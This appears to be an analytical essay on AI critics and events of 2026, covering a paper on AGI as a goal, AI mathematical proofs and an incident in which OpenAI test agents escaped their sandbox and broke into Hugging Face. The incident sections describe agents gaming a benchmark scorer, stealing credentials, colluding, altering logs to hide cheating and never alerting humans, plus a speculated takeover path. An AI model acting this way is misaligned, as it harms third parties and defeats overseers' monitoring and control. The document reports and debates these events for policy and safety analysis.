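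### AGI as a goal

Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 authors, including two from Google. It describes six "traps" that make it hard for a field to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

They call the first an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word to mean different things. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports the paper cites, OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

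Vagueness also encourages bad science. If nobody has defined AGI, no experiment can show that a supposed step towards it has failed, and researchers can choose whichever interpretation of a result looks best afterwards. Treating the choice of goal as purely technical is a related mistake, because judgements about intelligence, like judgements about health, depend on values. Calling something intelligent implies a view of which abilities are worth having.

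The paper uses "goal lottery" to describe a field adopting a goal because of money or luck. For example, most of the field neglected deep learning for decades, until it revived in the 2010s, partly because suitable chips happened to be available. A laboratory builds up "generality debt" when it promises a system that can do anything and so postpones deciding what the system is for. The term is based on technical debt, programmers' name for shortcuts that make more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone. The last trap is exclusion. AGI is supposed to affect everyone, but few organisations can afford the computing power to pursue it, and they seldom ask people in other disciplines, or the people affected, what they want.

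The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals at once and involving more people in choosing them. It also considers the reply that researchers should define AGI better. Some have tried, for example with graded levels like those for self-driving cars, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a definition that works. They answer that even a well-defined single goal would conflict with pursuing many, and that the term now has so much cultural weight that interested parties can claim AGI will bring paradise or catastrophe when they want more power and money.

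The criticism of the word "AGI" is persuasive. If the field must have one overall goal, the 16 authors suggest "the support and benefit of human beings", but that is at least as vague and as open to conflicting interpretations. They would leave the details to democratic discussion, which helps with legitimacy but gives an engineer little to work on.

The argument also weakens company marketing more than it weakens the case for concern about extinction. Someone can worry about systems that copy themselves, deceive their testers or break into networks without using the term AGI. Many people with that worry would also like laboratories to drop AGI as a goal, but their reason is that somebody might reach it. Mitchell went further in an interview that OODA Loop excerpted, calling AGI "just vibes and snake oil". Snake oil is a medicine that doesn't work, so the phrase suggests a judgement about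 what the technology can do, and the paper mostly avoids such judgements.

### Wolf's obedient students

Wolf did make a judgement of that kind in *The Einstein AI model*, a reply to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had written that AI might compress a century of scientific discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf uses his own life as evidence. He had always been a top student because he could see where a teacher was going and predict the exam questions. When he began his doctorate, he found that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book.

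Wolf thinks great scientists differ in kind from good students. Copernicus went against everything he had been taught, or "all his training dataset" in Wolf's phrase, when he proposed that the Earth moves round the Sun. Biologists had known for decades that bacteria use CRISPR as a defence against viruses before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf wrote that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and mostly filled gaps between things people already knew. He wrote that if current trends continued, Amodei's data centre full of geniuses would be "a country of yes-men on servers".

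Wolf partly blamed the tests. The hardest at the time, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consisted of difficult questions with known answers, which good students handle well. He suggested giving a model the background to a recent discovery it had not seen and checking whether it asked the right questions.

In a postscript, he said he expected AI to soon produce at least one formal proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', but said in advance that this would not count. In mathematics, he would count discovering a connection between unrelated fields and using it to propose a fruitful new area of research. He repeated his general argument to Fortune that June (Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*).

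### The record in 2026

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerned the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can lie exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size on a flat surface. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and reported that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on it within weeks.

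On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed list of values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that when the list of values is long enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

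The conjecture matters because it implies limits on what fast methods can guarantee. One example is the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee even slightly more, unless every problem in that large class also has a fast method.

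In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those earlier researchers had used, with a strange recursive construction. A code here is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists rushing to publish their own milestone before the machine's proof appeared.

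Then in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) takes its title from the paper that Mitchell wrote with Bender and Gebru. Aaronson added a note explaining that the title was ironic after readers rebuked him for insulting the models.

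METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can manage. Its testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. On METR's original tasks, the best models' time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would grow about 32-fold between March 2025, when Wolf wrote his essay, and November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

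Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Failed predictions

These results refute the claim that language models only recombine what people have written. That March, Mitchell (2026) had defended the parrot metaphor in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, explaining that it was meant to name a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. That is an error, but the case for the models' abilities no longer rests on fluency. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help, but the proof passed Lean's check, which style does not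 affect.

Wolf's essay holds up better than its title suggests, because he had expected models to produce impressive proofs. But he still underestimated them. The unit distance result connected distant fields, which he had said models did not do, and the Unique Games proof introduced an object that specialists did not recognise. Neither proposed a new area of research, so his highest standard may remain unmet.

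People also still chose the problems. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that humans gave the models the questions and the history of work on them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that researchers set the agenda and supply the first strategies. The ability Wolf cares about, asking the questions, therefore remains mostly untested, and METR's experiment with test design suggests that models were still weak at it in November. But Amodei's prediction doesn't require machines to ask the questions. If people supply good ones and AI answers them in days, science could still move much faster. Wolf's view that everything except a paradigm shift is "mostly noise" is also hard to apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

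Some critics will keep raising the standard. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical computer scientists once named the signs that would make them worry, including agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. He objects to people who see those signs appear and then say nobody ever doubted they would. This charge applies less to Wolf than to most, because he wrote down his standard beforehand, but he doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he thinks anyone has met it. Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli don't appear to have responded to the autumn's results either.

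### Arguments that do not depend on weak AI

The criticism of AGI as a goal still holds, since it never depended on AI being incapable. A system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't design a useful test shows why a single word describes AI's abilities poorly. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the paper's authors, takes a similar position in *What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, where he still calls a language model "language without intelligence" but grants that such language is "remarkably powerful". For anyone assessing the danger, that power matters more than whether the model is intelligent.

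The paper's claim that pursuing generality is bad for science has weakened, because companies that pursued general systems have now solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Spreading the same money over many narrower goals might have achieved more, but nobody can now assume it would have.

The question of who decides has become more pressing. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results, but released the prompts for only ten. Other mathematicians can check many of the proofs, but they can't study how the model found them or where it failed on the other problems. Open science would require making both possible. Bowne-Anderson (2026), in *Beyond Navier-Stokes*, treats the new mathematics as a matter of corporate power as well as human understanding.

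As models make fewer mistakes, arguments against autonomous agents based on inaccuracy weaken, but those based on safety and security become stronger because a more capable agent can do more damage outside its limits. Longer tasks also increase the temptation to cede control, since someone who hands over a long piece of skilled work doesn't want to approve each step. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) recounts the journalist Ezra Klein's remark, after the break-in at Hugging Face, that none of the agents coordinating inside OpenAI had ever checked with a human.

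## July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. No human had told them to. Hugging Face had dismissed loss of control in its comments to the EU the year before, and it had long argued that open models make AI safer. People on both sides of each dispute soon cited the break-in as proof.

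### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 puzzles that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to help with attacks to measure the most they could do. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet.

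Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), before either it or OpenAI knew where the agents came from. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents, and on 21 July the company publicly admitted it (OpenAI, 2026).

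The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords and keys for internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on the Hub, which could have spread the damage to anyone who downloaded them. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test, according to Hugging Face's fuller account from late July, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents could also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to part of its cloud.

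### What the August reports found

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published an independent one. The reports corrected the story most people had heard in July, that the agents broke in to steal the answers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone left one another messages on an improvised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any puzzle without solving it, but they inferred from the paper describing the benchmark that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the reason they gave most often in their written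 reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded some agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways and so made later agents more likely to do the same. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 puzzles, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the puzzles the agents discussed with one another. One agent wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. But Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that METR and Redwood found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and that none did so.

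The other cause was poor supervision. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models in training, but it did not do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests.

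Staff had several chances to stop the tests even without that monitoring. A team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the tests could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI then made some repairs and restarted the tests.

METR and Redwood looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and the extent of the damage. OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far the agents departed from them. In *Le storytelling autour de la sécurité des agents IA*, Manach (2026) objects that OpenAI gave the analysis to people with no expertise in computer security who already believed that AI might wipe out humanity. METR and Redwood studied the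 agents' behaviour, which is their field, rather than the security failures, and OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its account of the intrusion, so the objection is less serious. Their beliefs are still a reason to read their wording carefully, though they took no payment from OpenAI.

### The company's reading

Hugging Face said in its disclosure that autonomous, AI-driven attack tools were "no longer theoretical". It was describing misuse, because it still assumed that a person had launched the attack. On 20 July Delangue said he believed staff had caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). OpenAI's admission the next day showed that no person had launched the attack. Because the disclosure was about misuse, it was consistent with the company's comments to the EU, in which it had taken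 cyberattacks seriously. The company doesn't appear to have publicly withdrawn what it said in those comments about loss of control.

The disclosure became famous for its account of how staff analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the agents had done. They first tried models hosted by other companies, which refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers, which kept stolen passwords inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model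 ready in advance, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, cited the case without that qualification as a reason to stop limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform.

Delangue went further than the disclosure, telling Fortune that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" and that open source was the fastest way to give defenders the same abilities as attackers. In a statement OpenAI published with its admission, he said AI safety "will be solved in the open". On 25 July he asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" about the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He called the incident the first cyberattack by an autonomous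 agent, though the security firm Sysdig had reported a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier that month.

People who worry about extinction wanted the same disclosure. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who had testified beside Mitchell in 2024, asking OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Outsiders could correct the July story only because they had these transcripts. Publishing failures is therefore the part of Hugging Face's open-science programme that the break-in supports most clearly.

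Mitchell, Jernite, Pistilli and Luccioni were much less visible than Delangue. Neither company's announcement quotes any of them, and Luccioni had left Hugging Face by then. Mitchell had earlier warned that people could lose control of autonomous agents, and had also said that companies must answer for the systems they deploy. After the break-in, other people used these two ideas as rival explanations for it.

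### Loss of control or negligence

Many safety researchers saw the attack as a small case of what they had predicted. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 extinction statement, describes it as a demonstration of misalignment. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that it felt like "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She was struck by how many agents had cooperated, for how long, and how hard they had tried to hide their cheating. She argued that after another advance of that size, agents might set up a hidden operation inside the company that built them, draw newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring. She expected agents to be capable of starting such an operation within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

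Cotra's percentage is an impression, since nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. The evidence about the agents' aims is mixed too. Some stopped working on their own puzzles and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But they did so during a test and often got in one another's way. The agents' actions inside OpenAI between 13 and 19 July, which METR and Redwood did not examine, may be the most worrying part.

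Critics blame OpenAI for the incident. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning sign on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of the research model still running. They describe the incident as a series of ordinary operational failures for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour may end up building OpenAI's defence for it. Mitchell and Gebru had made much the same objection to the pause letter.

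Gebru objected to OpenAI presenting the attack as a "partnership" with its victim and said she had expected someone to go to prison, according to Combs in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI "completely reckless" in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* *OpenAI attaque Hugging Face sans faire exprès* (Oliver, 2026), published on a French site for free-software users, quoted the trade magazine L'Usine Digitale, which mainly blamed a test set-up too weak for the abilities it was measuring.

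Holding OpenAI legally responsible may be difficult. Schneier, a well-known security expert, asked why prosecutors had not charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. Hutchins answered that American law punishes people who *knowingly* break into a computer, and OpenAI may not have known. A civil negligence claim would not require proof that it knew. By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating.

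The two accounts of the July break-in are compatible. OpenAI can be to blame even though its agents carried out the break-in, and evidence that they had been getting round restrictions since May strengthens the case for negligence, because the earlier incidents gave the company reason to expect more. Some people hold both views. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. He said the public would not admire the chemical but would demand accountability and stronger protection against worse spills.

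If negligence was the main cause of the break-in, such incidents should become rare once companies properly isolate their tests, monitor them and stop them when an alert goes off. OpenAI's own findings about monitoring support this. If the main cause was that agents are becoming too capable and persistent to contain, incidents should continue even at careful companies and become harder to detect.

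The record so far doesn't settle it. After the attack, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that several of its models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April. The British government's AI Security Institute found that every model in one of its cyber studies cheated at least some of the time. So carelessness was not unique to OpenAI and may have been industry-wide. A better test will come from incidents at companies that had already adopted the safeguards OpenAI lacked in July.

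Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence that these agents "could not be controlled". OpenAI did stop them, but its best safeguard depends on reading the agents' written reasoning, and these agents tried, mostly without success, to falsify the records of what they had done. METR and Redwood had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the transcripts, and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. Even if a company cut the rate of attacks per agent a hundredfold, it would face as many attacks as before once it ran a hundred times as many agents.

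The two accounts also support different policies. Prosecutions and fines give a company a reason to run its tests more carefully, but they would not help much if nobody knew how to contain the next generation of models. Cotra's scenario supports slower development, and in late July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to help make a coordinated slowdown possible. A slowdown would not compensate Hugging Face, but governments can slow development and also prosecute or fine companies.

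### Language that makes agents seem human

Much of the argument over responsibility was about word choice. *Quand l'IA se rebelle* (2026), a report by the French radio station RTL, described an AI "rebelling" and attacking a "French start-up" on its own initiative. In a widely read account of the August reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described agents that formed "civilizations", felt frustration and sacrificed themselves.

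Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that such words imply feelings and motives that no one has shown to exist, and distract from the failures of OpenAI's managers. She points out that one agent's message, "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice", is no evidence that it felt anything or understood death. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rejects even "cheating" and "hacking", and says the agents followed a logical path that OpenAI had failed to close. In October Delangue also objected to a Netflix film that made agents seem human. His objection fits Mitchell's long-standing complaint about words such as "learn".

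Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when the behaviour is hard to understand without it. He is right about words that help predict behaviour, such as "trying" and "concealing". A chess player can predict a program's next move by assuming that it is trying to trap the queen, without believing that it enjoys chess. Similarly, someone who knew that the agents were trying to trick the scorer could have predicted that they would look for information about it and alter their logs. Patel is wrong about "comrades" and "death", which don't help predict anything further and suggest that the agents deserve blame or sympathy.

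Even Hugging Face's engineers needed such language. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" because it had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. That is one employee's interpretation, and a careful intruder would also avoid damage, but his point would be difficult to make without the word "trying".

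Avoiding human-like language for AI agents doesn't make them less dangerous. In *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton reports that readers of his newsletter, Platformer, told him there was nothing to worry about because agents have no intentions of their own. He accepts that talking about a model's values can excuse the people who built it, but argues that a company whose data is being stolen will hardly care whether the agent stealing it is sentient.

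"Rogue" is the most misleading of the words commonly used for OpenAI's agents, because it suggests that a well-behaved system suddenly changed. Their training had sometimes rewarded what they did, staff had seen similar behaviour for weeks, and the test asked them to attack software.

### Whether defenders need open weights

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for the limited claim that a company under attack needs a capable model that will not refuse to examine the attack. In July 2026, an open model was the one Hugging Face's staff could get immediately. The disclosure credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the log but not with stopping the agents, which a separate system for sorting security alerts had detected.

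The refusals were avoidable, even with closed models. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made limits on cyber abilities a condition of releasing American models. Companies can also make exceptions for people they trust. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders after the attack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that the American government arrange such access for its agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure.

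Vetted access solves only part of the problem, and it creates difficulties that open weights avoid. A small firm may not apply until an attack has begun, and large organisations will probably be approved first. A defender must also send its logs, including any stolen passwords, to another company. In this case, OpenAI ran the access programme and had unknowingly built the attacking agents, so a victim that relied on its models would have needed OpenAI's permission to use them to investigate OpenAI's own agents.

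The usual objection is that open models also help attackers. Ella Markianos, in her signed section of Newton's newsletter, points out that when someone uses a closed model in an attack, its maker can suspend the account or call the police, and that nobody can do either with an open model. She thinks a model as capable as the strongest closed ones might well help hackers more than defenders if everyone could download it.

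The power to suspend an account didn't help in July, because there was no outside customer to cut off and OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week after it had ended. But OpenAI's control over the research model did matter afterwards, because it could deactivate the model, encrypt it and restrict access to it. If the weights had been public, other people could have kept running the agents. Markianos also concedes that, as far as anyone knows, only closed models had broken out of their test environments. That may reflect which models were strongest more than any virtue of openness.

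Open models with no safeguards are already popular. ThreatDown, which sells protection against attacks, counted more than 6,000 models on the Hub whose uploaders advertised that they had removed the refusals, and 22 million downloads of those models in 30 days. The count doesn't show what people did with them. A model that never refuses is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and some of the downloaders were presumably defenders with the same problem as Hugging Face.

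Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used and replaced the stolen passwords within days. The Center for AI Safety argues that attackers generally have the advantage. It gives the example of a deadly pathogen that would kill many people before even an advanced model could produce a vaccine. The argument is much stronger for pathogens than for attacks on a company that can fix its own servers, but a hospital or a power grid may take months to install a fix.

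The break-in also shows that a defender may not need a model as strong as the attacker's. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, reviewers rated it as capable as GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was good enough to reconstruct an attack by more capable agents. This supports keeping models of roughly that strength open, but gives little support to publishing the weights of a model like the one that led the attack, whose marginal risk nobody has assessed. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, so their developers will have to decide, with little more evidence than this, whether to release them.

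## The sale to Nvidia and the question of whose interests the position serves

On 3 September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's researchers had argued that talk of extinction serves the firms that spread it. The same suspicion now applies to their own employer. Hugging Face makes its money from openly shared models and has agreed to join Nvidia, which sells the chips whose electricity use Luccioni measured.

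### The agreement

Shareholders will get about $11.9 billion in cash, and employees will get up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares to encourage them to stay, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, and nearly three times the company's 2023 valuation. The 2023 investors included Nvidia and its competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, so these competitors will receive some of Nvidia's money, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*.

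In 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Outlook Business. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that this time Delangue "came to me". Huang also said he would have liked the company to stay independent but that there were other bidders, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026). Salesforce was reportedly one of them.

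HotHardware's *It's Official* contrasts the sale with Delangue's remark that concentration of power is "the biggest risk in AI". Delangue told CNBC that he wanted to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team" (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). The Hub has been neutral partly because no chip maker owned it, but after the sale its neutrality will depend on Nvidia keeping its promises.

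Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep their word, lists four promises by Nvidia. Three are in the company's filing with the American securities regulator: the platform will stay open, people can upload and download the models they choose, and it will keep supporting other companies' chips. The fourth, from Huang's posts, is that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to build on the Hub or deploy through it.

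Nvidia could keep all four promises and still favor its own chips on the platform, for example by offering users cheaper computing on them or documenting them better than anyone else's. According to 虎嗅网, the technology site The Register raised this kind of worry and said regulators should block the deal. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told Deutscher that Nvidia could use the Hub to see which models and datasets were gaining users weeks before the technology press did. None of the promises limits what Nvidia may do with that information.

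### The antitrust review and Huang's departure

Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department has been investigating Nvidia's wider business practices for years, as Hess (2026) notes in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. By 29 October, the department had announced neither a challenge nor a "second request", the formal demand for documents that prolongs a merger review, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. A spokesperson would not discuss the case but said the department would continue to prioritize the development of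 superintelligence, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

NVIDIA announced on November 12 that Huang had resigned, effective immediately, but gave no reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, reports that the resignation followed a two-week scandal. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily. Delangue called it a very sad day and said that Hugging Face would fight harder than ever for open-source AI.

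The three promises in the filing are still the company's own. The fourth is weaker because the man who made it no longer works there, although his post was still on Nvidia's blog. Funding may matter more than the promises. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argues in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that Nvidia still has a financial reason to support open models, but that they were one of Huang's personal bets and his generous funding will very likely end.

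### The letter on open weights

Hugging Face and Nvidia had already campaigned together that summer. On 24 July they and 23 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Huang said he had co-written it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft "shepherded" it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter came out four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Hugging Face signed as a company, so its signature reflects company policy.

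The signatories argue that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI cheaply, keep the market competitive and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Hugging Face's staff had concluded the same from the break-in a week earlier. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Hugging Face did not hold itself to that standard in 2022, when it blocked GPT-4chan without proof that the downloads had caused harm. For a danger such as a model that helps make a pathogen, the standard would delay any protection until somebody had used the pathogen.

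The letter doesn't mention bias, consent, energy use or the disclosure of training data. Its signatories ask for open weights but largely leave out the rest of open science. They recommend "efficient, specialized models" for most work and the largest models only for the hardest problems. Luccioni gave similar advice to save electricity, but the signatories' reason is cost. They also look forward to AI spreading into billions of everyday tasks, which could use up whatever energy the smaller models save.

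OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. By 2 August Willison counted 235 names, including OpenAI's, and the version on Microsoft's website that month also lists Google, but not Anthropic. OpenAI's and Google's signatures count against the idea that closed laboratories talk about danger to suppress open competitors. But the two companies gave up nothing by signing, which was also true of the extinction statement in 2023.

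### What an interest shows about a claim

Nvidia favors open models for commercial reasons. Several of its biggest customers, including OpenAI and Amazon, are developing their own chips (Fortune, 2026). Open models create demand for its chips among thousands of smaller firms that can't make their own. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) adds that if competition drives down the price of models and cloud computing, more of the money will go to chips, with Nvidia "the chief beneficiary". Luccioni warned of a rebound effect in which cheaper AI might increase total computing, and Nvidia's investment pays off if she is right.

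Hugging Face has an equally clear interest in people thinking that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. Its business depends on shared model weights, and those fears are the main reason people give for keeping the weights of powerful models closed.

As with the warnings about extinction, such a motive matters only as far as a listener relies on the speaker's word. Probability theory has a rule for how much:

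odds after hearing a statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if the claim is false)

Delangue's remark that AI safety "will be solved in the open" is almost no evidence for the claim, because the head of Hugging Face would probably have said it anyway. If, to use invented numbers, there were a 95% chance of his saying it if it were true and a 90% chance if it were false, someone who began at 50% should move only to 51%. A speaker's interest can mean that their testimony provides little or no evidence for a claim, but it doesn't make the claim less likely. The same applies to Sam Altman's warnings about extinction, if Mitchell and Luccioni are right that such warnings are good for business.

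Suppose a Hugging Face employee reports that one of the company's models wastes electricity. People seldom invent findings that embarrass their employer, so suppose the employee would make this report with a probability of 50% if it were true and 2% if it were false. A listener who initially thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should raise that estimate to 96%.

This matters little for claims that outsiders can check, such as Luccioni's measurements, but a good deal for the company's statement to the EU that loss of control was "closer to a science-fiction scenario". That statement was a judgement, and the company was asking for lighter duties on the developers who supply its platform, so readers had reason to discount it even before July 2026.

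A company can benefit from its researchers' views without corrupting them. Mitchell had proposed model cards, and lost her job at Google, before Hugging Face hired her. Luccioni began measuring emissions before she joined, and had left Morgan Stanley in 2019 over how to justify AI's effect on emissions and water, according to Trellis. The company's money can't explain why they hold their views, but it may help explain why the public hears them so often, since a firm can hire people who already believe what suits it. Laboratories that employ researchers worried about extinction choose their staff in the same way, so counting sincere experts on each side is a poor way to settle the dispute.

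### How independent the researchers have been

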